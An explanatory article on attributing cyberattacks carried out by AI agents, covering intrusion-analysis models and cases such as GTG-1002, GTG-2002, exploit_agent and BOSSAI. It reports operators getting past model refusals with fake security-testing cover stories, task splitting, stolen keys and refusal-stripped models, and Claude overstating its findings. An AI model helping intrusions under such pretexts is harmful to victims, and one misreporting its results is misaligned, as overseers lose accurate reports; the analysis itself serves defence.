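# Attributing cyberattacks carried out by AI agents

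## How intrusions are attributed, and what an AI agent changes

In computer security, attribution is a judgement of who is behind an attack, made with a stated level of confidence. It is part of threat intelligence, the collection and sharing of evidence about attackers, their methods and their aims. Most people who attribute attacks work for security companies, intelligence agencies or police forces.

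The attackers that investigators learned to recognise were people. *APT1* (2013), a well-known report by the American security company Mandiant, described an espionage group that the company had followed through nearly 150 victims over seven years and traced to four large networks in Shanghai. The following year, US prosecutors indicted five officers of the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had identified. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) recounts that, according to the indictment, the officers set their servers to check for instructions during Shanghai business hours and turned them off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends.

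An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it use tools and choose its next steps towards a goal. It can run at any hour unless someone sets a schedule. When an agent carries out an intrusion, much of the evidence that investigators usually examine may reflect the software rather than the person who started it.

### Indicators, TTPs and ATT&CK

Most investigations begin with an indicator of compromise, which is a trace of an intrusion such as a network (IP) address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's whole contents, so identical files have the same hash and changing a single bit produces a different one. Defenders can share indicators in seconds and search for them automatically, but most indicators are weak evidence of who the attacker is, because anyone can rent an address that a spy used last month.

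Investigators make more progress with tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), an attacker's recurring ways of working. A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as getting into a network. A technique is a means to that purpose, such as a deceptive email, and a procedure is one attacker's way of carrying it out. The Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, approached employees of cryptocurrency companies with offers of highly paid jobs. The group reused this lure for years on different platforms, and Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives it as an example of a habit that let analysts link new campaigns to Lazarus.

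Analysts need a shared vocabulary to compare attacks, and many use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known for using them, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Hussain and Petrova (2026), in *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach*, count 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques in it. They trained five kinds of machine-learning model to match incidents to known groups using tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Accuracy rose significantly when they added the victim's location and industry, and the best result was 93.19%. An investigator's task is broader, because the attacker may be a new group, and a classifier of this kind can only choose among the groups in its training data.

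### An invented intrusion in the Diamond Model

Suppose a company makes cooling pumps for warships. One of its engineers receives a job offer by email and opens the attachment, which installs a small program that the attackers wrote themselves. The program contacts a rented server for instructions, using a nine-day-old domain name. Over the next two weeks, someone uses the engineer's account to reach the archive of technical drawings and copies the drawings of one pump, but not the payroll or the customers' card numbers. All this happens on weekdays, between eight and five in one time zone.

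Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, supply a way to organise such a case. Their unit is the event, one step of an attack, in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Those four features are the corners of the diamond. Formally an event is a list of pairs, each a feature with its own confidence value:

E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

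The dots stand for further features, among them the start and end times, the phase of the attack and its result. Caltagirone and colleagues leave the confidence scale for each organisation to define. The separate values matter because investigators can be sure of one corner and ignorant of another. After the first day at the pump maker, the diamond might look like this:

| Corner | What the investigators have | Confidence |
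|---|---|---|
| Victim | The pump maker, the engineer's laptop and account | High |
| Capability | A recruitment email and an unfamiliar program | High |
| Infrastructure | One domain name and one rented server | High that the attackers used them, low that nobody else did |
| Adversary | Nothing | None |

An empty corner is normal at this stage. Investigators fill it by pivoting, which means using what they know about one corner to investigate another. Starting from the infrastructure, they look up the domain's registration and find that the same email address registered two other domains. One of those appears in the network logs of a naval college, which gives them a second victim. On the college's machines they find an older build of the same program, and it contains a folder path with a nickname in it, their first fact about the adversary.

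Investigators have traced an online handle to a military unit. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration data to connect the handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Hartley then used pictures from an online photo album to connect Chen to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

Even a name at the fourth corner may be only half an answer. Caltagirone and colleagues separate the adversary operator, who conducts the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it. The person who copied the pump drawings may have no use for them. (Elsewhere in what follows, "operator" means the person or organisation that sets an AI agent running and gives it a goal.)

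Analysts then put the events at each victim in order as an activity thread, and gather similar threads into an activity group. The pump maker and the naval college would probably go into one group long before anyone could identify the attackers. The security company Trend Micro first gives such a group a provisional label, such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, where "Earth" stands for espionage. According to Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a review board grants a permanent name only when the evidence agrees across several corners.

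### Why behaviour is at the top of the Pyramid of Pain

The investigators at the pump maker now hold many kinds of trace, and some will stay useful longer than others. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco, ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to replace once defenders block them, with the hardest at the top. Its six levels, from bottom to top, are hashes, IP addresses, domain names, network and host artifacts, tools, and TTPs.

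Defenders can start with the indicators that are easiest for attackers to change. If they block the malicious program's hash or its server's address, the attackers can alter one byte of the program or rent another server. If they block the domain name, the attackers have to pay to register a new one and perhaps wait a day or two. Defenders may also find an artifact, such as an extra space in the browser name the program gives when it contacts its server. Blocking that forces the attackers to work out how they were found and rebuild the program. If the defenders learn to recognise the program in all its variants, the attackers have to find or write a new tool and practise with it.

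TTPs rank highest because people are slow to change how they work. At this level, defenders look for behaviour rather than tools. For example, they might look for an account that starts reading the drawing archive just after its owner has opened a stranger's attachment. Attackers can't evade this by changing their servers or code. They must, in Bianco's words, "learn new behaviors", which he considers the most time-consuming thing a defender can force them to do.

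Bianco's ranking was meant for detection. Analysts also use it for attribution because attackers are likely to reuse whatever they find hard to change on their next victim. But a trace that links two cases has to be rare as well as durable, and the pyramid measures only durability. Deceptive email is at the top of the pyramid but is too common to identify an attacker, while a hash at the bottom identifies a single file. The most useful evidence is both rare and durable. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important code modules that were not widely circulated.

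Trend Micro's analysts use fixed scores for this, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A single IP address gets D4, "not usually reliable" and "doubtful". Custom malware like that found at the pump maker gets A2, and repeated targeting of one sector gets B2. Hilt notes that attackers plant false evidence and imitate each other, so analysts have to assume that some signals are meant to mislead them.

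### From technical findings to a judgement of responsibility

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the technical (or tactical) level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they compare rival explanations of what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why that party did it.

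Uncertainty tends to grow as attribution moves from the program to the people behind it and then to their sponsor. The pump maker's investigators can establish from the laptop that the attachment installed the program. The attackers wanted one pump design, had time to write their own tools and kept a working week, which suggests a salaried team but would also fit a criminal group selling to order. Concluding that a particular navy sent them takes a further step, and the laptop may hold no evidence for or against it.

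Better evidence for the last step usually comes from sources other than the computers involved. When intruders stole material from the US Defense Department and other agencies in the late 1990s, in the case known as Moonlight Maze, investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. This is one reason Rid and Buchanan think states with strong intelligence services can attribute the most sophisticated attacks better than companies can. They write that attribution "is what states make of it", since how much effort a government makes depends partly on the damage and the politics.

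Working hours, language settings and file names are common clues, but they are weak because they are easy to fake. Investigators still use them to support conclusions that also rest on other evidence. Mistakes are stronger evidence. The operator of the drug market Silk Road once asked for technical help online under a username that he had also used to advertise the site, and the request included an email address with his real name.

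Since attribution is a judgement, analysts have to express how sure they are. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the analytic standard of the US intelligence agencies, requires them to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. An analyst could think it very likely that a foreign navy ordered the theft of the drawings, yet have low confidence in that view because it rests on one informant. Analysts usually grade their confidence as high, moderate or low. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that most US agencies accepted these three grades but disagreed on the criteria, which the directive had not defined. At the security company Sophos, high confidence requires, among other things, consistent reporting from several sources and a low potential for deception. Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* warns that such judgements can still be wrong.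 Governments often leave the grade out. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung studied states that had publicly blamed others for cyber operations, and its *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* reports that they stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

International law has its own test for the last step. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an army or an intelligence service, but ordinarily not for those of private hackers. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, listed the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Two matter most here. Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Courts have disagreed about how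 much control is enough. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operations in question, so the United States was not responsible for everything the contra rebels did, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the Court kept to its stricter test in 2007. The pump theft would therefore count as a state's act if the state had instructed the thieves to take the drawings, but might not if it had only given them a subsidy.

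### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by writing a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line and a web browser. The model outputs a request to use one of them, the program carries out the request and passes back the result, and the model generates its next step. This repeats until the model's output indicates that it has finished or the program ends the loop.

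The agent framework is the program around the model. It consists of the tools, the standing instructions, the memory and, where several agents work together, the way they divide the work. The model may run at a model provider, a company that runs it for customers and can see their requests. Or it may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing how they use it.

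*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents offer defenders, most of which would also help attackers. Agents examine the thousandth file as carefully as the first. They combine specialities that one person rarely has, and once an agent works, its owner can easily copy it.

How much of the attacker's own character survives in the evidence depends on how much the attacker did. There are four degrees of human involvement, and the theft of the pump drawings could have happened in any of them:

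- AI assists a person. The thief asks a chatbot to improve the recruitment email and does everything else by hand.
- A person directs the agent. The agent runs the commands, while the thief reads the results and decides which account to use and what to copy.
- The agent runs unattended on a person's goal. The thief asks for the drawings and comes back later to collect them.
- Nobody intended an attack. Someone gives an agent a permitted task, and the agent breaks into the pump maker's network in the course of it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was an attack that no person ordered.

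The victim may be unable to tell whether a person typed a command, approved it or never knew of it, because the command leaves the same line in a log in each case.

### Three assumptions under strain

Attribution by profile assumes that the attacker is a person who keeps the same habits from one network to the next. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a 2016 request by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for technology that would recognise individual hackers by behavioural and physical traits, over time and across devices. An operator who uses an agent can change the model or rewrite its instructions between victims, and the habits may change as a result. Investigators could then mistake one attacker for several. They could equally mistake several attackers for one, because many unrelated operators can run the same model in the same framework.

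Attribution also assumes that tradecraft is hard to copy. Attackers have forged evidence before. The malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang carried a forged header that imitated the Lazarus Group's code, and early analysis pointed to North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky exposed the deception, and US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. But that forgery was a detail in a file. To imitate another group's whole way of working, people would have to learn it, and Bianco's ranking depends on how much work that takes. An agent might need only a description, and published reports and ATT&CK contain many. Researchers have tested this by having AI agents imitate five state hacking groups.

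*Pyramid of Pain and AI* (Virtualization Review, 2026) argues that attackers with AI can now replace files, addresses and domains too fast for anyone to list them, so defenders should concentrate on techniques and behaviour, which last. This is sound advice on detection, because whoever wants the pump drawings still has to reach the archive. It does not settle attribution, because a defender can detect the theft without being able to tell from the methods used who carried it out.

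The remaining assumption is that investigators can infer intent from targets and timing. Rid and Buchanan give the usual inferences: stolen card numbers suggest organised criminals, product designs suggest economic espionage, and papers on military strategy suggest an intelligence agency. The first axiom of the Diamond Model is that every intrusion has an adversary "taking a step towards an intended goal". Lin divides a computer's errant behaviour into accidental and malicious, and notes that attribution usually becomes a concern only when the behaviour is malicious. But an unattended agent may copy a file because it was the first one it could open, at an hour that reflects only when its program started. If nobody intended an attack, there is no human plan to infer from the targets, although the break-in was not an ordinary malfunction either.

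These assumptions do not all fail at once, or in every attack. They hold almost unchanged when a thief only used a chatbot to improve an email. Some evidence does not depend on them at all, because somebody still has to pay for servers and for access to a model. The Diamond Model, by Caltagirone and colleagues, already includes service providers, the companies that knowingly or unknowingly keep an attacker's infrastructure running. A model provider fits this description, and it may have a record of the attack that the victim does not.

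### Dividing the question "who did it?"

Lin divided the question of attribution into three parts before AI agents were involved. In his example, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman named Karen. George, the man at the keyboard, is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site. An investigator might attribute the attack to Karen's machine, to George, or to whoever is ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on the purpose, since blocking the attack requires identifying a machine and making an arrest requires identifying George.

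An AI agent may carry out an intrusion with nobody at the keyboard, which changes the questions investigators have to answer. They have to determine whether the intruder was an agent, a person or an ordinary script. If it was an agent, they also have to identify the model, the framework it ran in, and who is responsible for it.

Identifying the model, finding the operator and assigning responsibility are separate problems, and solving one can leave the others open. An investigator who identifies the model has learned little about the operator if thousands of customers use that model. Someone who finds the operator through a payment record may never learn which model was used, and may not need to. Responsibility is the hardest of the three to establish because there can be several candidates: the operator, a customer who wanted the result, the framework's developers and the model provider.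 If nobody intended an attack, investigators who find the operator still have to establish what that person asked for and what the agent was permitted to do.

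## Anthropic's 2025 espionage case: attribution by the company that runs the model

In mid-September 2025, staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity by some of its users. They spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as they found them. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had been using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and named the group GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for actors it catches abusing AI.)

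Anthropic started with the attackers' accounts and found the victims through them, whereas most investigations, like the one at the pump maker, start from a victim and work back towards an unknown adversary.

### What the model did and what people decided

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

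The operators had built an agent framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The framework kept track of the overall attack. A person specified a target, and the agents surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found.

The agents needed a person's approval to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and to decide which data to take and keep. According to Anthropic's summary of the case, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude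 took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not define the unit of work. If the unit is time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples. People also built the framework and chose the targets, and it is unclear how the estimate counts that work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted the figure.

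For attribution, the percentage matters less than which decisions people made themselves. They chose the victims and the data, so those choices are evidence of what they wanted. The timing of individual commands is much weaker evidence because agents ran most of them. The case falls between a person directing an agent and an agent running unattended.

### What Anthropic could see and a victim could not

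A model provider normally has a customer's contact and payment details, along with the time and network address of each login. Anthropic did not disclose which of these details it used against GTG-1002. Tracing an account usually identifies an outside customer, although OpenAI recognised its own agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion.

The provider also receives the prompts, which victims would not have seen. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. This cover story is useful evidence because a provider can compare it with the list of targets. But operators choose what to write in their prompts, so they could also lie about their nationality.

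Request rates helped Anthropic show that software was driving the attack. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later. Claude also received far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

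Anthropic could also watch the agents attack several victims at once. An outside analyst would have had to collect evidence from each victim and argue that the intrusions were connected. The table compares what Anthropic could see with what one victim would probably have found in its own logs.

| Question | Anthropic | One victim |
|---|---|---|
| Was the intruder an AI agent? | Yes, its requests went through Claude | Perhaps: the commands came very fast, but a script could do that |
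| Which model was it? | Claude | No direct sign |
| Who else was under attack? | Roughly 30 organisations | Unknown |
| What did the operators say and approve? | Their prompts, including the cover story | At most, a pause before the next step |
| Who were the operators? | Account, payment and login details, possibly false | Network addresses, possibly of rented machines |
| Did the break-in succeed? | Claude's reports, some of them wrong | Direct traces on its own systems |

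On the last row, the victim has better evidence than Anthropic. Claude frequently overstated its results during the campaign, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic therefore could not treat Claude's account of a successful theft as proof that the theft had happened. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. If those teams worked without Claude, only the victims could have tracked their activity.

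Victims would have learned little about the group from the software they could examine. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers use, which were too common to identify anybody. The operators put their own effort into the framework that connected these tools to Claude. That framework was probably the most distinctive thing they made, and Anthropic was better placed to study it than any victim.

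### How well Anthropic supported the attribution to China

In its summary, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report states the same conclusion without a confidence level. Neither document gives the evidence for it. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it made the attribution and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. Readers therefore could not tell whether the finding would meet a standard like the one Sophos sets for high confidence. MITRE ATT&CK describes the attacker more cautiously, as "a likely China nexus espionage actor", which does not commit MITRE to a state sponsor.

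Security practitioners complained mainly that the report lacked indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, raised this objection and added that the techniques it described were off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted by The Stack, "Kostas T", called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it also gave defenders no hint about attribution.

Without indicators, defenders could not search their own networks for the group, and outside analysts could not test the attribution as they normally would, by comparing the group's servers with those of known Chinese groups. Beaumont's point about ordinary tools weakens the complaint a little, since the hash of a public scanning program would not have identified anyone. A server address or domain name might have been more useful.

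Anthropic did not answer the news site BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. According to the full report, the company had already notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Those organisations could look for matching traces in their logs. Everyone else could judge whether the techniques were plausible, but had to rely on Anthropic for the number of targets, the model's share of the work and the identity of the sponsor.

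Anthropic was later more open. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators such as network addresses and domains for several other groups. It refers to the 2025 case as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

The 2026 report also means that outsiders can no longer treat the scale of GTG-1002's operation as good evidence of a state sponsor. In 2025 Anthropic had described that scale as typical of nation-state campaigns. By 2026 it had seen criminals and a lone hacktivist run comparable campaigns with AI agents, and it warned investigators that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an attack. GTG-1002's targets are better evidence, because a group that breaks into government agencies and sorts stolen files by intelligence value is probably spying for someone. This does not point to China in particular, and it would fit a contractor as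 well as an intelligence service.

Two cases in the 2026 report show that a provider can publish a more specific attribution. In one, Anthropic linked a Russian espionage operation to a handle, "JackPoterz", and found it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Microsoft had separately described one of the operation's methods that July, so readers could compare the two accounts.

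The other operation, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic traced two of its operators to an undergraduate computing course in Hunan, China. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group's agents gathered material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, but its hands-on break-ins were all against victims inside China. Anthropic came close to naming the operators but did not establish whether anyone had directed them.

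### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a case, GTG-2002, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The case affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Claude helped set the amounts by analysing the victims' finances.

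In this case the notes made the motive plain, so nobody had to infer it from the choice of targets. The victims also had more information to give investigators than victims of espionage would, since an espionage group has no reason to contact its victims. Each note included its own contact address and a demand for a payment that someone would eventually have to collect.

The number of people involved was harder to judge from outside. A victim, or an analyst comparing several victims, might have assumed a gang was at work. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person using agents could now do what would once have taken a team. Anthropic later wrote that people had still been much more involved in directing this operation than in directing GTG-1002's.

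The most revealing evidence was a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read when it started work. In it, the criminal set out preferred tactics, techniques and procedures, an order of priority for targets, and a cover story about authorised security testing under support contracts. Anthropic's reconstruction of the file includes a request to communicate in Russian.

Analysts usually have to infer an attacker's habits from traces left at many victims. Here the operator had written them down in a file of instructions for Claude. A provider that found the same text under a new account would have good reason to link the two accounts, but it could not be certain, because a file is easy to share or sell. The request for Russian is even weaker evidence, because anyone can ask a model to answer in Russian. Claude also made many of the tactical and strategic decisions itself, so the instructions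 were only a partial guide to how the attacks would look.

Anthropic shared technical indicators from the case privately with partners. It did not publicly name the criminal or a sponsor.

### Where a provider's evidence runs out

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect. Some criminal agent frameworks of 2026 use locally run models. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, raised a related concern with the US Congress. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) describes adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and once someone releases it openly, no provider can interrupt its misuse.

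Attackers who want a commercial model can use somebody else's account. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. According to the 2026 report, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing, and the key also hides the thief's identity because the provider's records point to its owner.

A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties that spring worked for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real customers. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who trusted the billing record would have mistaken a victim for the attacker.

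Resellers sit between the provider and the operator. Some sell access through stolen keys and replace each key as it runs out, so one attacker's work may be spread over many unrelated accounts. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. An operator who bought this access could be honestly mistaken about which model carried out an attack.

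Even with a genuine account, a provider sees only the part of an operation that reaches its own models. Anthropic acknowledged in the GTG-1002 report that it could see only the use of Claude. The French-speaking hacktivist had agents check findings that came from different models. Another criminal group stole keys for several providers from a single AI company. If an operator has one company's model search for weaknesses and another's sort the stolen data, neither provider may see enough to recognise an attack, because the separate tasks can look harmless, as they did in the GTG-1002 case.

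Privacy also limits what a provider can investigate and share. A provider can reconstruct a campaign only if it keeps its customers' prompts and is willing to read them. Real security testers send prompts much like GTG-1002's, and theirs contain details of their clients' weaknesses. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the records also contain the work of the key's owner. An agent's transcript may include stolen files, so sharing it in full would spread the victims' data further. These are good reasons not to publish transcripts, but they leave outsiders with only the provider's summary of evidence they cannot examine.

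### What providers share with one another and with governments

Providers share information mainly through an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. By June 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement allows them to exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared all three kinds of information but does not state how much. The Forum also planned a trial with non-member companies.

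Under the agreement, members can share indicators and information about possible attackers, which could help them piece together an operation split across several models. However, the Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to an advanced model or to manipulate it. GTG-1002 would fit that definition because it deceived Claude. The definition less clearly covers a customer who uses a model with few safeguards to attack someone else.

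Outside information can also lead a provider to accounts it has missed. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. The company found many of their accounts through public reporting and then more through private exchanges with partners.

Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what they can share under competition and export-control law, and on when information they give an agency might become public.

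Governments also have to share information with companies. A provider may know every request an account has made without knowing which military unit is behind it. An intelligence agency may be able to identify the unit, even if it doesn't know about the account. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that knowledge of how hostile actors seek and use advanced AI will stay classified unless governments and companies build more trust. Trust was low when she wrote in July 2026. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the month before, then let it restore them less than three weeks later.

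Newer American initiatives deal only partly with attackers. In July the White House announced a coordination group that brings AI developers together with essential services, but it focuses on software vulnerabilities that AI finds, according to *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August an industry alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as a way to share threat intelligence about agents.

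On 12 November a presidential task force discussed standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters' account of the meeting, does not mention any rule being adopted.

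The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies exchange threat indicators with one another and with the federal government, and shields them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. A stopgap measure keeps the act in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

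## Criminal agent frameworks of 2026 and the traces their operators left

No provider has a full record of an attack if the operator splits it across several companies' models or runs an open-weight model privately. In 2026, investigators found some of the missing evidence on the attackers' own servers. Several operators had left the machines that ran their agents open to the internet, with prompts, keys and stolen files on them.

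### exploit_agent

The best-known find is exploit_agent, a system that Google's analysts discovered on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data away from their own computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the system public on 16 November. The analysts believe it carried out the first attack run from start to finish without human intervention.

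The exploit_agent system takes advantage of the delay between the release of a security update and its installation. An update changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old code with the new can show where the fault was. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes how the system makes this comparison continuously for popular web applications, using several leading commercial models and others that run locally. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an attack and carries it out.

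Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind on real targets. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, called this the first case the company had identified in which an attacker automated the search for a flaw, the writing of the attack code and the break-in.

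"Without a person in the loop" describes only those steps. Somebody still had to build the system, get access to the models and start it, so the agent was working unattended on a person's goal. It is unclear how much damage it did. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with it. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely, and some of the stolen data may have come from those scripts.

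### Why Google named neither a group nor a state

There are few clues to the operator's identity. Comments in the code and in a configuration file were in Russian, and victim data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes the attack to Russian speakers. Information Age more cautiously reports that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both. The distinction between developer and operator matters because people of any nationality can run code that a Russian speaker wrote.

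According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, a comment in the configuration file describes the language model keys as being "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", to be entered "right here, not in the chat". A developer may have written it for a colleague or customer, in which case at least two people were involved. But it also reads like an AI coding assistant warning its user not to paste secret keys into the conversation. If so, the comment shows only that somebody was talking to the assistant in Russian, or had asked it to write in Russian.

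The Russian comments and the label on the keys would be the easiest of these clues to plant. Anyone with a language model can have a program's comments rewritten in another language within seconds, whereas the people who forged evidence in the 2018 Olympics malware had to imitate a technical detail of the Lazarus Group's code. Victim data takes more effort, because somebody has to break into French websites or get the data from someone who has. But an attacker could choose real victims in order to mislead investigators.

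Carelessness is a simpler and more likely explanation than deception, though. Planted comments would have misled anyone only if somebody found the server, so the operator would have had to leave it open deliberately or prepare for its discovery.

The clues do not identify anyone, even if they are all genuine. Russian is an everyday language in several countries, and many criminals use it. Google could have named a group only if servers, tools or habits matched earlier attacks, and a state only with evidence of who gave the orders or received the results. French media companies might interest an intelligence officer, but the operator also had a script for deleting rival attackers' webshells. This suggests competition over ordinary, widely attacked websites, which fits a criminal at least as well.

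### BOSSAI and the Unit 42 campaigns

The security company Acronis learned far more about the operator of another system. *BOSSAI*, which Acronis published in November 2026, describes a network of 12 AI agents. The researchers could examine the network's whole infrastructure in a single working environment. Some agents built and maintained this infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. One person in Taiwan used the agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

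The researchers could also see what had gone wrong for the operator. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to search for or exploit vulnerabilities, and several repeatedly asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator then turned to "abliterated" models, open-weight models altered to no longer refuse requests. These were less effective, and the operator's hardware limited them further.

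All this suggests a persistent individual with modest resources. The motive is less certain. Acronis found no clear affiliation and presumed that the attacker wanted money, although the introduction to its report also refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". An investigator who had seen only the attack on Taiwan's emergency services might well have suspected the Chinese state. The evidence from the operator's side pointed to one person inside Taiwan. It doesn't rule out a foreign sponsor, but it gives no particular reason to suspect one.

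The number of agents in an operation is a design choice and does not indicate how many people are behind it. One person ran BOSSAI's 12 agents, and one person could also run an operation with 44.

Investigators at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked mainly from what agents had done on victims' systems. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used agents to move through several kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 against government, manufacturing, education and other sectors. Each time, the attacker planted a webshell on a vulnerable web application and then handed the attack to an agent.

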